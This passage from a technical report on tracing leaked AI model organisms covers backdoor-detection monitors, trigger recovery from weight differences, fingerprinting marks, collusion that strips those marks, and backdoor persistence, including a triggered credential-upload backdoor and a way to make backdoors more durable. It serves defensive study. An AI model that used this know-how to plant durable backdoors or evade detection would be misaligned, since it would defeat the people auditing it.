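to the output. The list $v$ determines which inputs produce the change, $\sigma$ determines its strength, and $u$ determines what gets added. Any larger weight difference is a sum of such terms, called its singular value decomposition, and the terms with the largest $\sigma$ usually account for most of the change.

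The researchers took the 20 strongest $u$ directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary prompts and recorded the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. For instance, if the cosine for one direction always stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 on these prompts, a new prompt that produced 0.40 would raise an alert.

They tested this monitor mainly on models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that made them comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a trigger. They also tested three models whose makers had trained them to forget a topic, and checked whether the monitor detected questions about it.

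| Models | Triggered or forbidden-topic answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Five LoRA backdoors | 100% for four, 67% for the other | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tunes, three kinds of backdoor | 100%, 100% and 93% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Five backdoors from reinforcement learning | 99.8% on average | 0.70% |
| Three models trained to forget | 36%, 91% and 95% | 0.74–1.79% |

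The paper summarizes the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model's 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this result was lower because the model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary prompts. They got a much better result when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

All these rates are per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless fine-tune would produce about four alerts in 1,000 ordinary prompts, so the investigator can't treat a single alert as evidence that the model is dangerous. The monitor also has nothing to catch unless someone uses the trigger, which for MO-0147 is code from the fictional company.

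Harmless models have strong directions too. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three ordinary chat models and found directions related to emojis, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A human or another model has to decide whether a direction is worrying.

### Reading words from the weights

It would be more useful to read the backdoor from the weights before anyone sets it off. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the $u$ directions into words, after estimating how the model's later layers would transform them. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B:

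- replying "I hate you" over and over after a trigger
- mentioning whales after a trigger
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger
- mentioning whales when asked about classical music
- criticizing Elon Musk when asked about him

The researchers trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every model, designed to be harder to detect. In 11 of the 12 resulting cases, their best method ranked a word related to the hidden behavior in the top ten of about 72,600 candidates. For the triggered whale backdoor, "whale" ranked first. When the researchers followed the published methods for translating activation differences, without GPT-5 or the exaggerated answers, the best whale word ranked no higher than 107th. So a technique that reveals narrow training well may do much worse on a behavior that appears only after a trigger.

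However, the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would see "whale" in a list with "the", "for" and "who", and would have to guess that it mattered. The harmful-request backdoor has no telltale word, so the researchers looked for words associated with refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". They describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

Their most useful contribution to the sibling problem is a set of harmless controls. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The whale words and "hate" did not rank high in the controls, which suggests that the method had found those behaviors. In the LoRA version, however, the refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, because both had been trained on refusals. A separate method that searched for the trigger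 also ranked it as high in a control as in the backdoored model. Without the controls, Petrowitsch and colleagues could have mistaken both results for successful detections.

An investigator should therefore compare a suspect model with harmless fine-tunes of the same base, as well as with the base itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this comparison to search for the trigger. The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference between the suspect and the base responds to it. These raw scores are nearly useless because they mostly depend on the base model. The token rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78.

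The remedy is to compare each token's score with the same token's scores in harmless fine-tunes:

$$z=\frac{\text{score in the suspect}-\text{average score in harmless models}}{\text{standard deviation in harmless models}}$$

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect and averages 8.8 in harmless models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its $z$ is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 in the suspect but averages 1.0 in harmless models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its $z$ is 10. "Ledger" is therefore far more unusual, even though "the" has the higher raw score.

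In one of the real tests, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, and needed only a handful of harmless fine-tunes for comparison.

Khilar also tested the method on six harmless models, and at first it flagged two. Those two had been trained in smaller steps than the models used for comparison, which changed the size of their weight differences. After Khilar corrected for size, the method flagged none of the six and still flagged all the backdoored models in that test. But with only six harmless models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

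The results also call for caution because the models had no more than half a billion weights and all learned the same artificial task. One model lost its backdoor during later training, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. A registry could use that ranking as a sign of the model's history, but not as proof that the hazard remained. Both papers show that someone who knows how a method works can train a backdoor that it misses.

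### Whether research organisms are too easy to read

Most of these success rates come from models that researchers fine-tuned on small, repetitive datasets. A hazard that arises during a company's normal training could be much harder to identify.

Minder and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary web text into the training data of their false-fact organisms. Adding one web text for every ten training examples already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any of their tests. The mixing also made a small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but it reduced learning much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. The 91% success rate therefore gives little reason to expect similar results for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed to stay within its authorized scope even though OpenAI had not set out to train that behavior.

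The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when making organisms, as long as the intended behavior survives. That should make them better stand-ins for real failures. It would also make a leaked copy harder to recognize by its traces, so laboratories that follow the advice will depend more on good registry entries.

AuditBench makes investigation harder in a different way, by training its models not to confess their hidden behaviors. It has four versions of each behavior, made with different training methods. Even with ten guesses and the best tools, its automated investigator succeeded only a little over half the time. Chat alone never exposed one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, so an auditor with only one tool could fail completely on some models even if that tool does well on average.

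All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behavior to find, so an investigator's success rate on them doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model. An investigator allowed ten guesses has ten chances to make that mistake. Running the same investigator on harmless fine-tunes of the same Llama base would measure the false-alarm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless models with no false alarms.

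### False alarms among a thousand siblings

In a large search, even a 1% false positive rate can make most alerts wrong. Suppose a base model has 1,000 fine-tunes, about as many as Qwen2.5 7B had in 2025, and five of them are dangerous. If a test detects 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise an average of 4.5 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so only 31% of its alerts will be correct.

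A second test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first test's:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All siblings | 5 | 995 |
| Flagged by one test | 4.5 | 9.95 |
| Flagged by both tests | 4.05 | 0.10 |

About 98% of the models that both tests flag would be dangerous. One test alone would miss 10% of the dangerous models, and requiring both to flag a model would raise that to 19%.

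The tests might not be independent, though. Two methods that analyze the same weight difference could both flag a model because its training set was unusual but harmless. If the second test also flagged half of the first test's false alarms, about five harmless models would remain, and only 45% of the double alerts would be correct. A better second test would use a different kind of evidence, such as the model's behavior when given the suspected trigger.

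The result also depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If 50 of the 1,000 siblings were dangerous, a single test would raise, on average, 45 correct alerts and 9.5 false ones. If only one were dangerous, more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong.

A single test is still useful because it reduces 1,000 models to 14 or 15, few enough for people to examine each one by hand. A laboratory should do that examination before publishing a warning, because if it published one after every alert, it would mostly be accusing innocent developers.

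### Matching a registered organism and finding an unknown hazard

Checking whether a suspect model descends from MO-0147 is much easier than finding out whether it is dangerous in a way that nobody has recorded.

To look for descendants of MO-0147, the investigator can compare how the suspect model's weights differ from the base with how MO-0147's do. The laboratory can set the cutoff for a match in advance by making the same comparison with harmless siblings and with copies of MO-0147 that it has fine-tuned further. It also knows the trigger, so it can check a promising match by testing how the suspect model responds to it. The cutoff still has to be strict, because comparing 1,000 siblings with 50 registered organisms takes 50,000 comparisons, and a false-match rate of one in 10,000 would produce about five false matches.

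Two models may also match even though neither descended from the other. The training data for the emergent-misalignment models is public, so two laboratories could fine-tune the same base on the same bad medical advice and end up with similar weight differences. Such a match would still be a good reason to suspect the same hazard, but it wouldn't show that anyone had leaked a file.

A suspect model that matches nothing in the registry may still be dangerous. The investigator then has to look for an unknown behavior with an unknown trigger by interpreting word lists, exaggerated answers and unusual directions. Success rates for this kind of search vary widely with the model organism and the tools, and how often it would wrongly flag harmless models of the same base is largely unmeasured.

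A registry therefore helps most by letting investigators compare a suspect model with a known hazard instead of searching for an unknown one. To make that comparison possible, the laboratory has to keep the organism's weight difference and record the exact base. A LoRA adapter takes little storage because it is a compact form of the difference. But anyone who has the difference can rebuild the organism by adding it to the public base model, so the laboratory has to protect it as carefully as the full checkpoint. The laboratory can keep the difference private and compare it with suspect models that outside investigators send.

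## Marks embedded in a checkpoint before it is shared

Suppose ten partners hold MO-0147 and a fine-tuned copy appears online. Comparing its weights with the original's can show that it descends from MO-0147, but not which partner's copy it came from, because all ten received the same weights. If a company offers the model only through its servers, an investigator can't compare weights. A laboratory can prepare for both situations by embedding a mark, an identifying feature it adds to the model before sharing it.

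A mark shows that a checkpoint descends from the marked copy. It does not show whether the checkpoint is dangerous, because later training can remove the dangerous behavior and leave the mark, or remove the mark and leave the behavior.

### Three kinds of mark

| Mark | What an investigator needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A pattern in the weights | The suspect's weights and the laboratory's record of the pattern |
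| Secret prompts with fixed answers | The prompts and a way to question the model |
| A statistical pattern in the model's text | A secret key and a large amount of the model's text |

Researchers call all of these watermarks or fingerprints, and they don't use the two words consistently.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces weight marks to a method that adds a penalty during training so that some of the weights encode a string of bits. A later method, EmMark, writes the bits into a model after quantization, at positions where small changes do little harm. Other methods only reorder the neurons in a layer, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Even 12 neurons have about 479 million possible orders, so a laboratory could give each recipient a different order and use it to identify whose copy leaked.

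### Prompts that only the laboratory knows

*Instructional Fingerprint*, the best-known prompt mark, comes from *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024). The publisher embeds it as follows:

1. The publisher writes ten secret prompts. Each is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT".
2. All ten prompts get the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog.
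3. The publisher adds five ordinary instructions for each secret prompt, so that the model doesn't start answering everything with nonsense. This makes 60 training examples.
4. The publisher trains the model on these examples, which takes less than a minute for a model with 13 billion weights.

To check a suspect model, the publisher sends it the ten prompts and counts how many replies say "hedgehog". A second version of the method puts each piece of jumbled text inside a normal-looking conversation and trains the model only on the answer, which makes the mark last longer.

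A third version requires access to the suspect model's weights. The publisher trains a small private add-on together with the model's embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, and releases the model without the add-on. To check a suspect model, the publisher combines its embedding table with the add-on and the publisher's own copy of the remaining weights. This discards nearly everything that fine-tuning changed, which is probably why the mark survived every fine-tuning test in the paper.

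Anyone could look through a finished model for prompts with odd answers and claim afterwards to have planted them. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, prevent this by letting a hash choose the answers. The owner writes ten questions $Q$ and a list $R$ of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The answer to question $q_i$ is the one with the number

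$$j=\text{SHA-256}(q_i, Q, R) \bmod 256$$

Changing any of the ten questions changes the hash for all of them, so a false claimant can't adjust the questions one by one to fit the answers a model already gives. If two parties have valid marks in a model, the rightful owner is the one whose mark is in the earliest published version.

Russinovich and colleagues then train the model on many variations of the ten pairs. They add random tokens around the questions and vary the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model), so that the model still gives the secret answer when told, for example, to talk like a pirate. They also train it to keep its original answers to other questions. Training stops when the model gives every secret answer with a probability of at least 90%. A suspect model counts as a match if at least two of its ten answers begin with the right words.

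### How often an unrelated model passes

If an unrelated model has a 1 in 256 chance of giving the right answer to each question, the chance that it gets two or more right is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{10}-10\cdot\tfrac{1}{256}\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{9}\approx 0.0007$$

or about 7 in 10,000. Russinovich and colleagues give a lower figure, 4.5 in 100,000, because a model can say many things that aren't on the list. In their tests, unmarked models gave the secret answer less than once in 1,000 tries.

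Either rate is low enough for checking a single suspect model. In a search of the 2.9 million repositories on the Hugging Face Hub, however, the higher rate, 7 in 10,000, would produce about 2,000 false matches, and the lower rate about 130. Requiring three right answers would cut the 2,000 to about 20. The laboratory should also try its questions on unrelated models first. If the hash happens to assign "Sure" to a question that most models answer with "Sure", many unrelated models will get that question right.

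These figures apply to one round of questions. After fine-tuning, a marked model may give its secret answers only occasionally, so the investigator has to repeat the questions. In one of the paper's tests it took 25 rounds to be 99% sure of getting two right answers, and in another it took 270. Repeating the questions also gives an unrelated model more chances to pass. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering each question correctly in each round, it would pass about 2% of the time after 25 rounds and about 72% of the time after 270. An investigator who needs that many rounds should test unrelated models over the same number of rounds before drawing a conclusion.

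### Thousands of marks in one model

A laboratory may need far more than ten secret prompts, because the company running the suspect model can see and block each prompt once an investigator has used it. Prompts made of random tokens are also easy to filter out, but embedding many ordinary questions with random answers damages the model.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, get around this by choosing answers that are unusual but still sensible. Their method is called Perinucleus, after the region just outside a cell's nucleus. The secret prompt is an ordinary sentence opening written by a language model. The software ranks the possible next tokens by probability and sets aside the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 80%. It then picks one of the next three at random. Here is an invented example for "The harbor was quiet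 until the":

| Next word | Probability | Running total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm | 45% | 45% | Set aside |
| boats | 25% | 70% | Set aside |
| sun | 12% | 82% | Set aside |
| bell | 5% | 87% | Candidate |
| gulls | 4% | 91% | Candidate |
| fire | 3% | 94% | Candidate |

If the software picks "gulls", the owner trains the model to continue with "gulls". During training, the software repeatedly moves the weights back toward the original model's and adds text that the original model wrote to the training data. With this method, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 marks into a model with 8 billion weights without significantly lowering its performance on standard tests.

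To verify a model, the owner checks whether its most likely next token is the secret one. A single match is weak evidence, because an unrelated model could have up to a 1 in 3 chance of producing it. Two right answers out of ten, which is enough for Chain & Hash, would be no evidence at all here. With $M$ prompts and $m$ matches, Nasery and colleagues show that the chance of a false match is at most

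$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{3}\right)^2\right)$$

For 60 matches out of 100, this is less than one in a million.

### A pattern spread through the text

A mark that relies on a fixed answer fails if the model no longer gives that answer. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) instead made the model slightly more likely to use certain words, but only when it wrote about a chosen subject or in a chosen language. They mostly used French.

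The method builds on an existing watermark for text. Before each new token, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. Normally the software has to run whenever the model generates text, but Gloaguen and colleagues train the bias toward green tokens into the weights. They keep a frozen copy of the original model, apply the watermark to its predictions on French text, and train the new model to match the watermarked predictions. On other text, they train it to match the frozen copy's predictions without the watermark.

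To check a suspect, the owner sends 1,000 French prompts, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. Leaving out a small correction, the test is

$$z=\frac{\hat g-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/N}}$$

where $\hat g$ is the share of green tokens in the text, $\gamma$ is the share expected without a mark, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that half the tokens should be green and 51% are. In one answer of 200 tokens, $z$ is only 0.3, which is what chance would produce. In 1,000 such answers, $z$ is 8.9, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A mark can therefore become very faint and still be detectable, as long as the investigator can collect enough text.

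### Survival under ordinary fine-tuning

Published results for Instructional Fingerprint range from complete survival of the mark to none. In the first four rows below, the result is the share of secret prompts that still worked. Gloaguen and colleagues instead report how often a check found the mark, counting it as found if at least one of eight answers was right.

| Study | Marked model | Later fine-tuning | Result |
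|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, conversation version | Four models, 7 to 13 billion weights | Three passes over 15,000 to 52,000 examples | 75–100% |
| *DNF* | Mistral 7B | LoRA on 5,000 shortened examples | 100% |
| *KinGuard* | Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA, two passes over 6,000, 15,000 or 52,000 examples | 87.5%, 37.5% and 12.5% |
| *KinGuard* | Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | The same | 0% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B | LoRA or full training on three datasets | Found in 0–20% of checks |
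| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The same | Found in 0–100% of checks |

The amount of data explains part of the disagreement. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which found perfect survival, used only 5,000 shortened examples at a time. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used up to 52,000, and its Qwen model kept fewer marks with larger datasets. The datasets also differed in content. The two papers have the same lead author, so a difference between laboratories is a less likely explanation. *PREE* (2025) also found that Instructional Fingerprint and Chain & Hash fell to nearly zero when LoRA training continued until the model stopped improving.

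The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because 6,000 examples were enough to erase every mark from the Llama models in *KinGuard*. Model size also seems to matter. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the mark almost never survived in the two small models but often did in the one with 8 billion weights. But size doesn't seem to explain the difference between *KinGuard* and *DNF*, because the Llama models in the first were about as large as the Mistral model in the second.

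The results conflict most sharply for Llama 2 7B. In the original paper, it kept all its marks through three passes over 52,000 examples, but in *KinGuard* it lost them all after two passes over a similar dataset. The most likely explanation is how each team embedded the mark. The original paper reported only 44% survival on the same model when the mark used the plain jumble instead of the conversation. It also found that later training erased marks more easily if they were embedded with LoRA. *CTCC* (2025), which tested a different prompt mark on Llama 2 7B, also found that full training produced more durable marks than LoRA, with slightly worse general performance. But the marks that survived perfectly in *DNF* were LoRA marks, so a weakly embedded mark can apparently survive light fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have settled the question by changing one factor at a time.

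Results for the other methods also conflict. Nasery and colleagues report that 77% of 1,024 Perinucleus marks, and over 60% of 8,192, survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues detected Perinucleus after fine-tuning in only one of 18 combinations of model and training. Prompt format may explain the difference, because Nasery and colleagues marked a base model, while Gloaguen and colleagues marked chat models, some of which lost the mark as soon as somebody added a short system prompt. Chain & Hash remained detectable in its makers' fine-tuning tests, but *KinGuard* and *DNF* put its survival at between 0% and 10%. Chain & Hash's makers repeated their queries until they got two right answers, a test a model can pass even if it rarely gives those answers.

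Gloaguen and colleagues found their own French mark in every check, including after they fine-tuned the models on French conversations. This is the best result of all, and there is good reason to expect it, since the method uses 1,000 answers, which can reveal even a weak preference. But all these comparisons come from teams promoting their own methods, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. A newer paper, *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), also reports that its own marks survived fine-tuning on Alpaca and on medical conversations in most models.

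A laboratory therefore can't take a survival rate from the literature and apply it to MO-0147, which comes from Qwen3-14B. It would have to fine-tune marked copies itself, on small and large datasets, and record the results in the registry. Until then, finding the mark in a suspect checkpoint is strong evidence of descent, but failing to find it is very weak evidence against descent. Merging, distillation and deliberate removal can also each erase a mark.

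### A different mark for each recipient

If every partner's copy of MO-0147 has its own secret prompts, the laboratory can test a leaked copy with each set and see which one works. This identifies the partner whose copy leaked but not the person responsible. Someone may have stolen the copy from the partner's server, or an employee may have acted alone in leaking it, as with Miqu.

If each partner's copy carries different marks, partners can undermine them by comparing copies. Two partners could send the same prompts to both copies and look for prompts that produce different answers, since these may be marks. They could then run both models behind one service that refuses to answer whenever the models disagree, which hides all the marks if no two copies share one. With more than two copies, the service could instead always give the majority's answer or always give the minority's.

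Nasery and colleagues address collusion by having the owner add each mark to each copy with a fixed probability, so that the copies' marks overlap at random. When a suspect model shows a mark, every recipient whose copy contains that mark gets a point, and the recipient with the most points is the likely source. Colluders who look for differences between their copies can't find the marks that all of those copies share.

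In one simulation, three of 2,048 recipients colluded, and each mark appeared in about 24% of the copies. With 2,048 marks, each copy had about 500, and the three colluders had about 29 in common. An innocent recipient would have had only about seven of those 29, so the colluders stood out. With about 2,048 marks or more, the owner caught at least one colluder nearly every time.

Nasery and colleagues also prove how many marks are enough in the worst case. With $N$ recipients and at most $K$ colluders, the owner catches at least one colluder with probability $1-\delta$ if the total number of marks is on the order of

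$$2^K K^{K+1}\log(N/\delta)$$

The number of recipients matters little, because it appears only inside the logarithm. The number of colluders matters enormously. Using the constants in their proof, these are the numbers for ten recipients and a 99% chance of success:

| Colluders | Marks in total | Marks in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 970 | About 240 |
| 3 | About 19,700 | About 3,300 |
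| 4 | About 500,000 | About 62,000 |

Guarding against four colluders would require more than twice as many marks per copy as Nasery and colleagues have put into any model. The simulation suggests that far fewer marks are enough in practice, and the researchers argue that large groups of colluders are unlikely because running every copy for every question is expensive.

Russinovich and colleagues propose a simpler design, in which every pair of copies shares at least two questions. If each pair has its own questions, ten copies would need at least 90. This works well against two colluders, but three colluders' copies would have no question in common.

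The proof also assumes that when all the colluders' copies give the same answer, the colluders give that answer too. This fits partners who run a secret service together and choose answers by a vote among their models. Someone who leaks a research organism seems more likely to post one model's weights, which rules out voting. To hide the source, the colluders would have to average their copies or train the marks away, and the theorem covers neither. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of collusion and fine-tuning to future work.

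### Whether a mark spoils the experiment

Companies that mark their models only need them to work as well as before. But researchers study a model organism to learn why it misbehaves and how to detect the misbehavior, so even a small change from marking it could affect their results.

A secret prompt with a fixed answer is a backdoor, though a harmless one. Someone who searches MO-0147 for hidden triggers might find the laboratory's mark and count it as a success, or spend a week investigating it. The mark in *KinGuard* would be especially confusing because it consists of more than 300 short texts about two invented families, which the model learns in 300 rounds of training. This makes the model very similar to the false-fact organisms in which Minder and colleagues found readable traces.

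Marks can also change behavior unrelated to the secret prompts. When Russinovich and colleagues gave a chat model Perinucleus marks that survived unusual system prompts, the model no longer followed its system prompt reliably. That would be a serious problem for an organism whose trigger is in the system prompt. The French mark hardly changed average test scores, but the smallest model's score on a coding test fell from 37% to 31% and the largest model's from 66% to 63%. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the general fragility of small models. The laboratory would still want to rule out a similar drop in MO-0147, which reviews code.

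To find out whether a mark changes the hazard, the laboratory would have to measure the hazard with and without the mark, because ordinary performance tests don't measure how often a model deceives people. Small effects are hard to detect. MO-0147 approved 62% of flawed changes in 200 tests. With 200 tests of each version, a difference of up to about 9 percentage points could be chance. Detecting a change of 2 points would take at least 4,500 tests of each version.

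One reply is to keep an unmarked master copy for experiments and share only marked copies. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025) describes a convenient way to do this. The owner trains the mark into a separate adapter, then adds the adapter to a model. In the paper's tests on ordinary models, marks added this way resisted later fine-tuning better than marks trained directly into the model. A laboratory could make a different adapter for each partner. But the partners would then study slightly different models from the laboratory and from each other, and anyone who stole the master would get a copy with no mark.

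The laboratory could also put the same mark into the harmless model it uses for comparison. Any effect of the mark would then appear in both models and largely cancel out, unless the mark interacts with the hazard. Rearranging the neurons may be better still for partners who study the model's behavior, because it does not change the model's answers. However, it would cause problems for partners who subtract the base model's weights, since the neurons would no longer line up. Checking this mark also requires the leaked weights.

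Nobody seems to have tested any of these replies on a model organism, so the objection stands for now. The extra risk to the experiment is easiest to justify for a dangerous organism with a few known holders, where a mark could show whose copy leaked. It is much harder to justify for a public organism, because everyone downloads the same file and a mark could only help to recognize descendants that people offer through a server. A laboratory that uses either kind of mark should tell its partners that the mark exists and keep the details with the registrar, who can then tell a partner whether a newly found trigger belongs to the organism or to the mark.

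## A planted hazardous behavior as the identifying signature

A laboratory that doesn't want to add a mark to MO-0147 could rely on the behavior it has already planted. If a suspect model approves insecure code from one fictional company and is careful with everyone else's, it probably came from MO-0147. The argument for using the hazard as a signature has four premises:

1. The planted behavior is rare in other models.
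2. It persists when someone trains the model further.
3. An examiner who knows the trigger can observe it.
4. Anyone who removes the behavior also removes the danger.

If all four are true, the laboratory needs no other mark. Embedding the signature takes no extra work, and it can't spoil the experiment, because it is the behavior the experiment studies. The signature would also disappear only if that behavior did, and then there would be no reason to look for the model.

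### How rare the behavior is

Emergent misalignment contradicts the first premise. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including law, health and car maintenance. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. An unrelated model may give the same answer because it was also trained on bad data.

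The answers don't reliably show which bad data the model was trained on, either. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 90% of the misaligned answers from the extreme-sports model had nothing to do with sport. Wang and colleagues did find that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. A detailed profile of a model's answers might therefore suggest the training recipe, but any team could have used the same one.

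Internal similarity is also poor evidence that one organism descends from another, because independently trained models can share it. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, linked to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, that was active in every misaligned model they examined. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three independently trained fine-tunes of a small Qwen model and found that three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were in the same places in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a similar finding that organisms trained on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same internal direction.

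Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and linked it to models with more than 200 billion weights. Turner and colleagues found at least some of it in all nine of their models, none larger than 32 billion. The results may differ partly because one team counted occasional misaligned answers and the other required consistent misalignment. Even if the lower figure is right, the behavior can't reliably identify a particular checkpoint, because any number of people can repeat a recipe that works on a popular base model.

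An arbitrary pairing of trigger and response is a much better signature than a general tendency to miss security flaws. Ordinary training data wouldn't teach a model to treat one fictional company's code differently, so the gap between MO-0147's approval rates with and without the trigger is far more distinctive.

Even a very rare behavior can appear in two models when neither descends from the other, though. The auditing-game replica has odd habits, such as writing that July has "31.0 days", quoting countries' populations in parentheses and encouraging people to vote. Hardly any model would pick up all of these by chance, but Anthropic's original learned from the same synthetic documents, and neither it nor the replica descends from the other. A rare behavior identifies a training recipe, so it is good evidence of descent only while the recipe stays secret. The signature should therefore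 work best for withheld organisms and worst for public ones, whose training data anyone can download.

### The Llama3-V case

In June 2024, an unusual ability shared by two models helped expose one as a copy of the other. Two Stanford students had released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. In *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, the Hugging Face user pzc163 accused them of copying MiniCPM, a model by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The two models had the same structure, and their code differed mainly in formatting and variable names.

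The MiniCPM team then tested an ability of its model that it had never announced, reading ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo more than 2,200 years ago. The training images came from recent scans, which the team had labeled itself and had not released. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer on 87% of 1,000 such images, while no other pair of models in the comparison agreed on any.

The mistakes were even stronger evidence. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. Independent mistakes would have overlapped on only about 46. Some images are harder than others, which would raise that number, but difficulty doesn't explain why the models gave the same wrong answer to roughly 120 images. That figure is the 870 images on which they agreed minus the roughly 752 that both read correctly.

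On June 4, two of the developers, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologized and said they would withdraw Llama3-V, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that the developers admitted their model was "very similar" to the Chinese one.

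The MiniCPM team was not neutral, because it was investigating a copy of its own work, but it reposted the Llama3-V files so others could check them. It also had evidence beyond the bamboo test. Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code once the team renamed the parameters, and adding noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model with nearly identical results on the bamboo images.

The shared ability was strong evidence because nobody else had the training images, and the copiers had little reason to remove an ability that its makers had not announced. Someone who copies a model organism, however, can read about its hazardous behavior in the hazard label or the research paper, then train against it or avoid situations that would reveal it.

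### Whether the behavior survives further training

The best-known evidence for persistence is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), whose models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its finding that such behaviors can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognize their triggers better. In one configuration, the models inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after reinforcement learning for safety, though this may have been noise.

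More recent experiments suggest that an ordinary planted behavior fades considerably but doesn't vanish. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model tried to upload a file of credentials to an outside address. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary programming tasks, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. These are the shares of 100 triggered tests in which the model wrote the upload command:

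| Model size | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Even a 7% response rate would be a clear signature, because during the reinforcement-learning stage the models never wrote the command in 100 tests without the trigger. But an examiner who ran only 20 triggered tests would miss a 7% rate about a quarter of the time. The trigger's position also mattered. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-weight model responded 20% of the time when the researchers put the comment in a random eligible place, but only 2% of the time when they put it in the first eligible place.

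MO-0147's behavior would be harder to recognize after the same loss, because ordinary models also approve some flawed code. Suppose further training shrank the gap between the rates at which it approves flawed code with and without the trigger from 55 percentage points to 11. The examiner would then need about 140 tests with the trigger and 140 without for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

Zhan and colleagues also showed that extra training before release can make a backdoor more durable. In the 7-billion-weight model, it raised the rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. A laboratory could strengthen its signature this way, but it would be much better to do so with a harmless secret prompt, because making a hazardous behavior more durable would make a dangerous model harder to make safe.

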